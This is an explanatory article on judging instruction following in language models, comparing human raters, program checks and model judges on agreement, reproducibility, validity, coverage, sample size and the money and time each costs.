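# Human Evaluation and Automated Benchmarks for Instruction Following: Cost, Reproducibility and Coverage

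## What it means to follow an instruction, and three ways to judge it

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to do what a prompt asks. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants on these models need to know how well a model does this, and researchers need to know whether a change in training helped. To find out, both give the model a set of prompts and judge its answers. A fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. The judge can be a person, a short program or another language model. The choice of judge affects how much the evaluation costs and how likely a second team is to get the same result, and it limits which instructions the evaluation can include.

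### Requests and constraints

The prompt "Explain inflation, in under 100 words, for a ten-year-old" contains a request, which is the task the user wants done, and two constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet. The request is to explain inflation. The word limit is a verifiable constraint because a short program can count the words. The intended audience is a semantic constraint because it takes judgement to decide whether a ten-year-old would understand the answer. A model follows the instruction when it answers the request and meets both constraints.

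Benchmark authors make similar distinctions under other names. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that add constraints over several turns, calls the request the "carrier task" and uses a language model to extract it by removing every output constraint from a prompt. The inflation prompt would become "explain inflation", while a prompt consisting only of "use under 100 words" would have no carrier task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) separates the core task from "hard" constraints on length and keywords and "soft" constraints on style, reasoning method and structure. These categories depend on what a constraint is about and don't quite match what a program can check. A demand for exactly five bullet points is "soft" because it concerns structure, but code can count bullets.

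Some semantic constraints leave more room for opinion than others. The benchmark in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) includes topic and tone but leaves out clarity and fluency because they "often solicit subjective responses". Suitability for a ten-year-old probably falls in between, since most adults can spot a word a child would not know but may disagree about how much a child can understand.

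An answer can succeed at the request and fail a constraint, or the reverse. A clear 130-word explanation of inflation breaks the limit, while "Prices change" meets it but explains almost nothing. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of models that score other models' answers, describes this as a dual objective and acknowledges that nobody can say in advance which failure is worse. To work around this, it compares only answers from the same model, which keeps response quality (how well an answer serves the request, apart from its constraints) roughly level. It also leaves out constraints that made good answers nearly impossible, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. A single score for instruction following weighs the two failures against each other, even if the evaluator didn't choose the weights deliberately.

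### One answer, three judges

Suppose a model answers the prompt like this: "Inflation is a sustained rise in the general price level, which erodes the purchasing power of money. Central banks respond by raising interest rates." The answer is accurate and 24 words long, but most ten-year-olds would not understand it.

A rater is a person who judges model answers, and the form determines what judgments they record. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked raters for an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and a series of yes-or-no judgments, including whether the answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. A rater might give the inflation answer a 4 and judge that it does the task, but would struggle with the constraint item because the answer keeps one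 constraint and breaks the other, and the form has a single box for both.

A program check is code that returns pass or fail for one verifiable constraint. Here it splits the text at the spaces, counts 24 words and returns a pass. It would pass any other text of under 100 words, even one on an unrelated topic, and it doesn't check whether the text suits the audience. The programmer has to make some decisions even for a word count, such as whether "ten-year-old" is one word or three, but the code then applies them to every answer.

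A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which follows an earlier survey, the judge receives one or more answers, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. For the inflation answer, it might return 5 out of 10 and comment that the vocabulary is too hard for a child. If the evaluator's criteria mention accuracy and brevity but omit the audience, the same judge might return a 9. Many evaluators therefore write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, which a rater can also use. For the inflation answer, the criteria could be that it explains that prices rise, is under 100 words and uses words a ten-year-old would know.

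Human judgement is the rarest of these methods in published benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 13.0% used human ratings for at least part of their scoring and 17.1% used model judges. Exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored correct one, appeared in 81.3%. It does not work for the inflation prompt, which has too many good answers to store. Program checks avoid this problem by testing a property of the answer, such as its length, instead of its exact wording.

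### Agreement, reproducibility, validity and coverage

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same verdict on the same answers within one study. If six of ten raters decide that a ten-year-old could not follow the answer about central banks and four decide that one could, two raters picked at random will agree only 47% of the time. The raters may all be careful and still disagree because they have different children in mind.

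Reproducibility is how closely a repeated evaluation returns the scores or the ranking of the original. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, took the idea from metrology, the science of measurement, which distinguishes repeats under the same conditions from repeats under changed ones, such as a new operator or instrument. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls these reproducibility under same conditions and under varied conditions. Belz illustrates the difference with a fragment of a torc, an ancient neck ring, in the British Museum. Seven weighings over some 30 years ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams. The largest drop followed a 1991 treatment that removed dirt and corrosion, which means that much of the disagreement came from a change in the object. Without the museum's notes on that treatment, the scales or the staff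 would have looked unreliable.

Automatic scoring does not guarantee a repeatable result either. Belz collected eight scores for one program that grades language learners' essays. Even when teams copied the original conditions as closely as they could, the scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.726, partly because the teams' computing environments differed. Belz measures this spread with CV*, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. Identical scores give a CV* of 0, and these eight gave 3.8. But the teams ran the grading program again for each repeat. A word count on a stored answer is the same every time, whereas a language model that writes a new answer to the same prompt may go over the limit on the second attempt.

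A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues tie the difference between validity and repeatability to two kinds of error. Random errors make repeated scores vary, so repeating the measurement reveals them. Repetition doesn't reveal systematic errors, which shift every score in the same direction.

For example, suppose an evaluator reports the word counter's pass rate as the share of answers that explain inflation to a child. The counter passes the answer about central banks in each of a hundred runs, so its CV* is 0. Each verdict is correct about the length, but the report is wrong because the counter doesn't check whether the answer explains inflation to a child.

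Published evaluations contain the same mistake in less obvious forms. *Veritas* (2026) audited the scoring programs of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks that models carry out with software tools. Running the programs confirmed that 27 of 82 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One program compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer", and it would do so on every run.

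Model judges can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.275 and 0.340 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Human inconsistency can hardly explain this, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The correlations for the model judges should not be taken as typical, since both judges were several generations behind the best current models and the answers came from a very weak one. Model judges can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* reports that the model judge of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

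Coverage is how closely a benchmark's instructions match what users ask for, in kind and frequency. It is close to what Bean and colleagues call content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured, but coverage also includes how often each kind of instruction occurs. A benchmark of 500 instructions that each set a word limit could be an excellent measure of whether a model obeys them, but it would reveal little about a model whose users mostly want help with emails.

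### From rater comparisons to program checks

The study by Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained on human judgements to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who supplied training data and then served as raters. The main measure was how often raters preferred a model's answer to a baseline's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, from which it was trained, about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

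Raters who had supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time and favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is some evidence of reproducibility. Validity was less certain because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and raters had to infer from the text what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences could differ from what the customer intended. They also report that most comparisons had only one rater because of cost, which hid any disagreement on those items.

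Coverage was the study's strong point because its prompts came from real use. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering. Public datasets leaned towards classification and question answering, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to how easily automatic metrics can score such tasks.

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (November 2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues argued for going further in that direction. They wrote that human evaluations are "expensive, slow, and not objectively reproducible", and that model judges may be biased or limited by their own ability. They also noted that the standard of success is unclear for instructions such as "write with a funny tone". Their benchmark, IFEval, therefore consists of prompts with verifiable constraints, which short programs check. In the inflation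 prompt, only the word limit would count towards the score.

The IFEval paper gives no prices, timings or repeated studies to support its complaint about human evaluation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, repeated the complaint in almost the same words, also without measurements. The complaint does have a long history. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found recurring concern about inconsistent criteria, differences in raters' expertise, heavy workloads and unstable rankings. They also list a hazard of automatic evaluation, software bugs that persist even when results reproduce. Poor human ratings can undermine model judges too, because researchers usually validate a judge by its correlation with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this correlation proves little if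 the human scores are poor.

The IFEval paper criticises human evaluation for its cost, speed and reproducibility, and evidence can support one of these criticisms without supporting the others. Cost is the money needed for enough judgements to tell two models apart, and a fair comparison would include the labour of writing and testing program checks. Speed is the time between collecting the answers and having a usable result, and using more raters can shorten that time without saving much money. Testing reproducibility requires repeating a human evaluation with new raters and comparing the scores or the ranking. OpenAI's second group of raters provided a milder test than independent teams would, because they came from the same vendors and worked for the same company on the same project.

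## Choosing raters, questions and sample size for a human evaluation

Anyone running a human evaluation must choose the raters, write the questions, set a rule for handling disagreements, and decide how many answers to collect and how many raters should judge each one. These choices depend on one another. For example, a vague question needs more raters than a precise one. Telling apart two models of similar quality also takes far more prompts than telling apart two very different ones.

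### Who rates

Most evaluators recruit crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online), students or experts, and some rate the answers themselves. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged longer texts written by models. Of the papers that described their raters, 50% used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

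Crowd workers are quick to recruit in large numbers and may resemble ordinary users more than researchers do, but the evaluator knows little about them, and some will rush. Students are easier to train, although those from one university tend to be similar in age and education. Experts can catch mistakes that other raters miss, such as a plausible but wrong explanation of what causes inflation. But they may be worse at judging whether a ten-year-old would understand the explanation, and a primary school teacher would be a better choice for that. Authors know exactly what the criteria mean, but they want their own model to win and may recognise its style even when its name is hidden.

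Two crowds can give different results even after screening. In *HELM Instruct* (February 2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues had two crowds rate the same answers from four models. One crowd worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the other through Scale AI, a company that sells human-labelled data. The researchers started with 19 Mechanical Turk workers who had done well in an earlier study and kept the 16 whose ratings were within one point of the researchers' own on more than 85% of 17 test examples. Scale's workers took the same test and then had to stay accurate on hidden test cases. The one-point allowance makes the test a fairly weak filter on a scale of 1 to 5, since a worker who always answered 4 would pass every example that the researchers had rated 3, 4 or 5.

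Each crowd gave two ratings per answer on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 rated the same answers. Across all criteria, correlations between pairs of these four evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, and they disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.66 with those from Mechanical Turk but at 0.56 with those from Scale, so how good a judge it appeared to be depended on the crowd it was compared with. Claude's correlations were 0.50 and 0.48, respectively. Both models date from 2023 and worked without the guidelines and graded examples that the crowds received, which may have hurt their performance.

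When Zhang, Mai and colleagues averaged the ratings within each of seven prompt sets, much of the disagreement disappeared, and GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.85 with Mechanical Turk and 0.90 with Scale. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so raters who are unreliable on a single answer can still be useful for comparing models over hundreds of answers.

### What to ask them

Human evaluations have no standard question format. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues coded, 26% used yes-or-no judgements, 22% choices between two answers, 22% Likert scales (graded options, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and 21% numeric scores.

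An absolute score, such as 4 out of 5, shows how far an answer is from ideal, while a pairwise choice shows only which of two answers is better. A model can therefore win most of its comparisons while breaking most of the constraints it was given, if the other model is worse. *HELM Instruct* uses absolute scores partly for this reason. It also scores each criterion separately, because one overall choice can hide a trade-off. Zhang, Mai and colleagues illustrate this with two answers about getting the smell out of gym shoes. One is two sentences long and the other lists seven steps, so raters who want brevity and raters who want detail will choose differently.

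In a pairwise comparison, a harsh rater is harsh on both answers, whereas absolute scores depend on each rater's habits. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared professional translators who had marked errors in the same machine translations. The translators' scores followed different distributions, and the researchers suspected that some translators marked errors as major that others considered minor. If a lenient translator rates more of one system's output than another's, that system will look better than it is.

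Yes-or-no criteria suit constraints because each question is narrow. The evaluator still has to decide how raters should score near misses, such as four examples when the prompt asked for five. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), a project to train a model that checks constraints, counts any omission as a failure in its rating guidelines. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats four examples the same as none. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing model judges, added a "partial" label for such cases, and its raters needed it for only 33 of 653 constraints. A bigger weakness of yes-or-no criteria is that they cover only what the evaluator thought to list, so an answer can pass them all and still be dull or confusing.

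Evaluators can combine the formats. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, used 1,054 private prompts written by more than 40 people. For each task, a rater saw two models' answers to one prompt, judged each on 12 yes-or-no criteria, and then rated their preference between the two on a seven-point scale. Three raters did every task separately. Their ratings then went through two rounds of review, and internal auditors rechecked a random 10% of the tasks.

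This thorough protocol takes a lot of work. Scale AI compared each pair of models at least 50 times. If it compared every pair of the 19 models on the final leaderboard, that makes 171 pairs and at least 8,550 tasks, or 25,650 sets of ratings with three raters per task, before any review. Even so, the models in third to eighth place scored between 86.58 and 84.17, with overlapping margins of error. The reviews probably caught careless ratings, but they may also have removed real differences of opinion. When a reviewer corrects one rater to match the other two, the three ratings become less independent.

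### Why raters disagree

Inter-rater agreement can look high by chance when it is given as a simple percentage. If two raters each say yes to 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters agreed on 91% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters.

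Raters agree well when they judge one constraint at a time. In *MCJudgeBench*, three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.877, although all three rated only a tenth of the 141 instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports agreement of 0.94 between two experts who gave yes-or-no verdicts on 250 answers. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in groups, two raters judged whether an agent had violated a constraint in each of 75 messages and agreed on 89% of them, for a kappa of 0.75.

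Raters agree much less on overall preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large datasets in which several raters judged the same pairs of answers. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.268 in MultiPref, where raters chose the better answer, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, where they scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The prompts and raters also differed from those in the constraint studies, so the type of question may not explain the whole gap. Still, raters should find it easier to agree on "Does this have exactly two sentences?" than on "Which is better?"

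The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters. Ambiguous instructions are a source in the data. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are reasonable, and more careful raters could not determine which one the user wanted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements they analysed and 22% of those from HelpSteer2.

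Raters may disagree because the task's criteria are vague. If they must judge whether an answer is "helpful" without being told to whom, some will think of a beginner and others of a specialist. A pilot with a few raters can reveal this problem before the main study. The evaluator can ask the raters why they disagreed, then rewrite the question and test it on new answers.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang, Wang and colleagues identified. It played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, for example, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of cases respectively, and factual or other errors to 14% and 24%. A pair can have more than one cause. Assigning the causes takes judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when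 they labelled the same cases independently, with kappas just under 0.6.

Raters can also be careless or have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human choices that companies use to train models, describes raters who pick an answer only because the form requires one and others who form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. The paper lists low test-retest reliability as a sign of missing preferences, so an evaluator can check for this by showing some pairs to the same rater twice. A "no preference" option should also help.

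A bias that all raters share does not show up as disagreement in the data, and it can even raise agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note earlier evidence that raters favour longer answers on the whole, even though individuals differ about how much detail they want. Raters may also favour a confident tone when they cannot easily check the facts. Adding raters with the same bias would make the wrong result look more certain. It is better to ask about each constraint separately, give raters time and sources to check claims, and compare the lengths of the winning and losing answers.

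### Resolving disagreements

When two of three raters say an answer meets a constraint and the third disagrees, a majority vote records a pass and an average records 0.67. A discussion might produce either verdict, and some evaluators discard answers on which the raters are not unanimous. These rules can produce different scores from the same ratings, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues coded described such a rule. Of these, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% sought consensus.

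Majority votes are cheap and limit the damage from one careless rater, but a narrow split counts the same as a unanimous verdict. Discussion works well when a rater has overlooked a sentence or misread the instructions, but it also lets confident raters talk others out of a legitimate view. Dropping every answer on which raters disagree makes the remaining data look reliable, but it removes the difficult cases, which may be the ones that distinguish two good models.

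*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from errors such as inattention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects raters' beliefs and experiences. It recommends correcting the noise and keeping the disagreement for analysis. If raters disagree about whether an answer meets a word limit, the cause is almost certainly a mistake. When raters split six to four on whether an answer suits a ten-year-old, the evaluator can report the split instead of forcing a single verdict.

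### How many comparisons

Even if two models are equally good, one will usually win slightly more comparisons by luck. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal models.

Suppose raters would prefer model A to model B in 55% of all possible comparisons. The number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish this win rate from 50% is approximately

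n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.50, the win rate for equal models, and p₁ is 0.55. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level in a two-sided test, and 0.8416 to 80% power. The numerator is 0.9800 + 0.4187, or 1.3987. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 782.5, so the study needs 783 comparisons. Model A would have to win at least 419 of them, or 53.5%, for the result to be significant. If its true win rate is 55%, about four in five such studies would find a significant result.

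| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Ties also increase it. If raters call a fifth of the pairs a tie and the evaluator leaves those out, the 55% example needs 979 comparisons to keep 783.

For scores on a scale, there is often no such simple formula. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation instead. The evaluator assumes a difference between the models and a plausible amount of variation among prompts and raters. A computer then generates thousands of artificial datasets and runs the planned statistical test on each. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

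They applied this method to a common design of the time, in which three raters scored 100 items. Under the variation typical of most of their datasets, the design had too little power to detect differences between models smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That is a large difference for two competing models.

A small study can mislead even when it finds a difference. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer system B, and a study of 25 people has about a 30% chance of detecting this. At least 18 of the 25, or 72%, must choose B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in favor of B from a study of that size overstates the preference. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see exaggerated improvements.

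### More prompts or more raters

The figure of 783 assumes independent comparisons. Asking three people to judge each of 261 pairs also produces 783 judgements, but they contain less information because raters tend to agree about the same pair. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of raters per pair and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. With three raters and a correlation of 0.3, the 783 judgements are equivalent to about 489 independent ones. To regain 80% power, the evaluator would need 418 pairs and 1,254 judgements.

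The same reasoning favours more prompts when the total number of ratings is fixed. For N prompts with k raters each, the uncertainty in the average difference between two models is roughly

variance = (variation among prompts) / N + (variation among raters) / (N × k)

If the total number of ratings, N × k, is fixed, the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides them among prompts. The first term shrinks as the number of prompts, N, grows, so one rating on each of 600 prompts gives a more precise average than three ratings on each of 200.

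Riley and colleagues tested this with real ratings. They collected nearly 140,000 judgements of short passages translated from English into German or Chinese, with three professional translators rating every system's version of each document. By repeatedly drawing subsets of these ratings, they could simulate many small studies with the same design and see how often the studies agreed. They call their measure stable ranking probability. It takes each ordered pair of studies and asks whether every significant difference in one also appears, in the same direction, in the other:

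stable ranking probability = (ordered pairs of studies that pass) / (all ordered pairs of studies)

For example, suppose one study finds that system A is significantly better than B and that C is significantly better than D. A repeat succeeds if it also ranks A above B and C above D, even if its differences aren't significant. If it reverses either pair, it fails and gets no partial credit for the other.

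Riley and colleagues found that, at every budget they tried, rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. They also recommend giving all the systems' outputs for one input to the same rater. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs freely. In an instruction-following study, one person would rate every model's answer to the inflation prompt and another would rate every answer to the next, so a harsh rater would lower all the models' scores together.

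The evidence for their other advice is weaker. They recommend giving raters equal workloads, but this helped only with the German data. With the Chinese data, uneven workloads gave more stable results, which they attribute to excessive differences between raters on individual documents. They also mildly favour converting ratings to z-scores, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This helped most in studies that had ignored their other recommendations.

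These results come from machine translation, with expert raters who knew the task well. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks and less experienced raters may need a different balance. Card and colleagues, for instance, suggest using more raters per item. Their advice does not directly contradict the translation results, because adding raters to 100 existing items increases the total number of ratings, which Riley and colleagues held constant.

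Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that a rater who judges many items brings the same habits to each one, so those ratings are not independent either. They used real judgements of toxic and unsafe text to simulate comparisons of two models, and made one model worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored this grouping, 500 ratings seemed to be enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch with its own group of raters, 2,500 were needed.

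The best number of raters depended on what the evaluator wanted to measure. In that dataset, one rating per comment was enough to measure accuracy against the most common label. In another, where 123 people had each rated 350 conversations, 40 to 100 ratings per conversation worked best for measuring how well a model matched the full range of opinion. An evaluator who wants to rank models by average score can therefore start with one rater per answer and spend the rest of the budget on prompts. Some answers still need a second or third rater, because a study with only single ratings cannot measure agreement. Learning how opinion divides on a constraint such as suitability for children requires many raters per answer.

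### What published studies do

Published evaluations are usually much smaller than these calculations suggest they should be. In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues coded, the median sample was 170 items and the median number of raters was three, counting only papers that reported these figures. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size. With 170 independent pairwise comparisons, a study would have about a 25% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. For 80% power, the better model would need to win about 61% of the time. A typical study could therefore easily miss a small improvement. The 25% figure is not an estimate of how many papers reached the right conclusion, because many used scores or yes-or-no questions instead of pairwise comparisons, and some compared models with large differences.

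Readers often cannot check the design of a human evaluation. Mei and colleagues searched papers for 20 details that would help someone assess or repeat a study, and more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Only 29% mentioned payment, 46% reported inter-rater agreement and 9% included a measure of statistical uncertainty such as a confidence interval. Any mention of a detail counted, however incomplete, so these figures overstate how many papers reported each detail fully.

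A larger review found similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model agreed with the final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. Papers reported recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%, but training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Only 34.1% of tasks had guidelines complete enough for someone else to repeat the work, whereas about half of the papers in the smaller review included some form of guidelines.

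Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when a major group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers consistently gave less detail when people were evaluating a model than when they were building a dataset, and were more likely to omit recruitment, pay, training and quality control.

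## What human judgements cost in money and time

The IFEval paper called human evaluation expensive and slow but gave no price. An evaluator can estimate one before recruiting anybody:

cost = prompts × raters per answer × (minutes per judgement / 60) × hourly pay + recruiting + training + review + platform fees

A judgement here is one rater's verdict on one answer, or on one pair of answers if raters compare them. With 200 prompts, three raters, four minutes per judgement and pay of $18 an hour, the ratings take 40 hours and cost $720.

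### What recurs with each new model

The evaluator pays once to write the prompts, guidelines and rating form. Recruiting and training raters are also mostly one-off costs, although replacements for those who leave need training. The evaluator pays for ratings again with every new model, along with review and platform fees, which grow with the number of ratings.

The question format affects how much rating work each new model requires. Raters giving absolute scores need to rate only the new model's answers, while raters making pairwise comparisons must judge them against other models' answers. Under Scale AI's rule of at least 50 comparisons per pair and three raters per comparison, adding a twentieth model to a leaderboard of 19 could take 950 comparisons and 2,850 sets of ratings.

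Building a benchmark can cost less than using it with human raters. The reported labour cost of one 2024 benchmark, a set of 1,150 complex instructions, was about $2,800, or $2.40 per instruction. This paid 12 college students to write the instructions and their scoring questions, compare pairs of answers, and judge whether answers met the criteria. The total probably leaves out the researchers' own time. Another team can reuse the instructions without paying this cost, but still has to pay for judgements of its own models.

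### Two prices from 2023

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, put human evaluation at $1.30 and 257.8 seconds per query, against $0.06 and about 2 seconds with GPT-4 as the judge. Human evaluation was about 22 times as expensive and took about 129 times as long. The human raters were ten students at KAIST, a Korean university, who scored answers from 1 to 5 on skills such as factuality and conciseness.

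Ye and colleagues do not define "query", so these figures are hard to interpret. Three raters judged each instruction, and each rater scored four models' answers to it. If one rater earned $1.30 and took 257.8 seconds per instruction, the pay was about $18 an hour. If 257.8 seconds was the total for all three, each rater took only 86 seconds to read four answers and give about twelve scores, which seems too fast. The figures are therefore more likely to be per rater. In that case, $1.30 may have covered four answers, while GPT-4 probably judged one answer per query. Human scoring would then cost about 33 cents per answer, only five times as much as GPT-4.

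Detailed judgements can cost more even when the hourly pay is lower. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) hired people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in fields such as medicine and law to judge answers to their own questions. The experts judged the accuracy of each claim and the reliability of its source, and revised the answer where necessary. This took 13.83 minutes per answer on average. At $15 an hour, each answer cost about $3.46, plus bonuses when the work took longer than expected. Having one expert judge each of the 2,177 answers would take about 500 hours and cost about $7,500 before bonuses.

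### A worked example

Detecting a 55% win rate requires 783 comparisons. If three raters judge each one at FLASK's price and speed, their 2,349 judgements cost about $3,050 and take 168 hours. One GPT-4 verdict per comparison costs about $47 in total and takes 26 minutes, even if the evaluator runs the comparisons one after another.

This estimate assumes that FLASK's figures are per rater and that comparing two answers takes as long as FLASK's scoring did. The human total falls to about $1,020 and 56 hours if $1.30 already covered all three raters, or if the evaluator uses one rater per comparison, which is all the power calculation requires.

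The sum also leaves out platform fees, review and training. If a platform charged 30% on top of pay, it would add about $920. A reviewer who spent one minute on each judgement at the same pay would add 39 hours and $710. Training would add less in a study of this size. A one-hour tutorial like the one Ye and colleagues held would add ten hours and about $180 for ten raters. In their own study of 200 instructions, those ten hours would have added almost a quarter to the 43 hours of rating.

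Human evaluation usually takes more calendar time than these hours of rating, even with several people working at once. Ten raters who each work two hours a day would need nine working days to finish 168 hours of judgements. Before that, the evaluator has to recruit and train them, run a pilot and perhaps rewrite the questions. Afterwards, reviewers check the ratings, and raters may have to redo some of them. Hiring more raters shortens the rating but lengthens recruiting and training. A model judge avoids most of this waiting, so a team can use one to compare several versions of a model in a day.

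### Expert grading in 2025 and 2026

Some newer evaluations use tasks that students or crowd workers cannot judge well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals in each occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation, or about $47 an hour. The actual cost was probably higher, because the graders were more experienced than typical workers.

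The researchers collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At $86 each, they cost about $170,000 for every new model. This estimate is probably too high, because a grader who returns to a familiar task should work faster. Patwardhan and colleagues report elsewhere that the average comparison took "over an hour". At one hour each, the total would still be about $94,000. They cite cost as their reason for offering an automated grader, though they do not consider it a full substitute for the experts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

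Medical evaluation has similar costs. HealthBench is a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical answers in Google search, reports that HealthBench's data includes 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 answers. Researchers use these grades to check whether a model judge agrees with physicians. Even at one minute per grade, the grading would have taken about 1,015 hours. Most of this work is done only once, because a judge that passes the check can grade later models without new physician ratings.

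For *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) paid physicians about 860,000 yen for 80 planned hours of work on 80 cases, or about 10,750 yen an hour ($72 at 150 yen to the dollar). The plan allowed 30 minutes to adapt each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers, who checked the criteria and graded one model's answer. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking model judges with fewer human labels, puts expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour and notes that some tasks take several hours.

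The table gives the cost of the worked example's 2,349 judgements at these rates. The physician and oncologist rows use FLASK's time per judgement, so they show the effect of pay alone.

| Source of the rates | Hourly pay | Minutes per judgement | Working hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, students | $18 | 4.3 | 168 | $3,050 |
| Malaviya and colleagues, experts hired online | $15 | 13.8 | 541 | $8,120 |
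| Hisada and colleagues, physicians | $72 | 4.3 | 168 | $12,100 |
| *Metric Match*, highest oncologist pay | $500 | 4.3 | 168 | $84,100 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, professionals | $47 | 109 | 4,267 | $202,000 |

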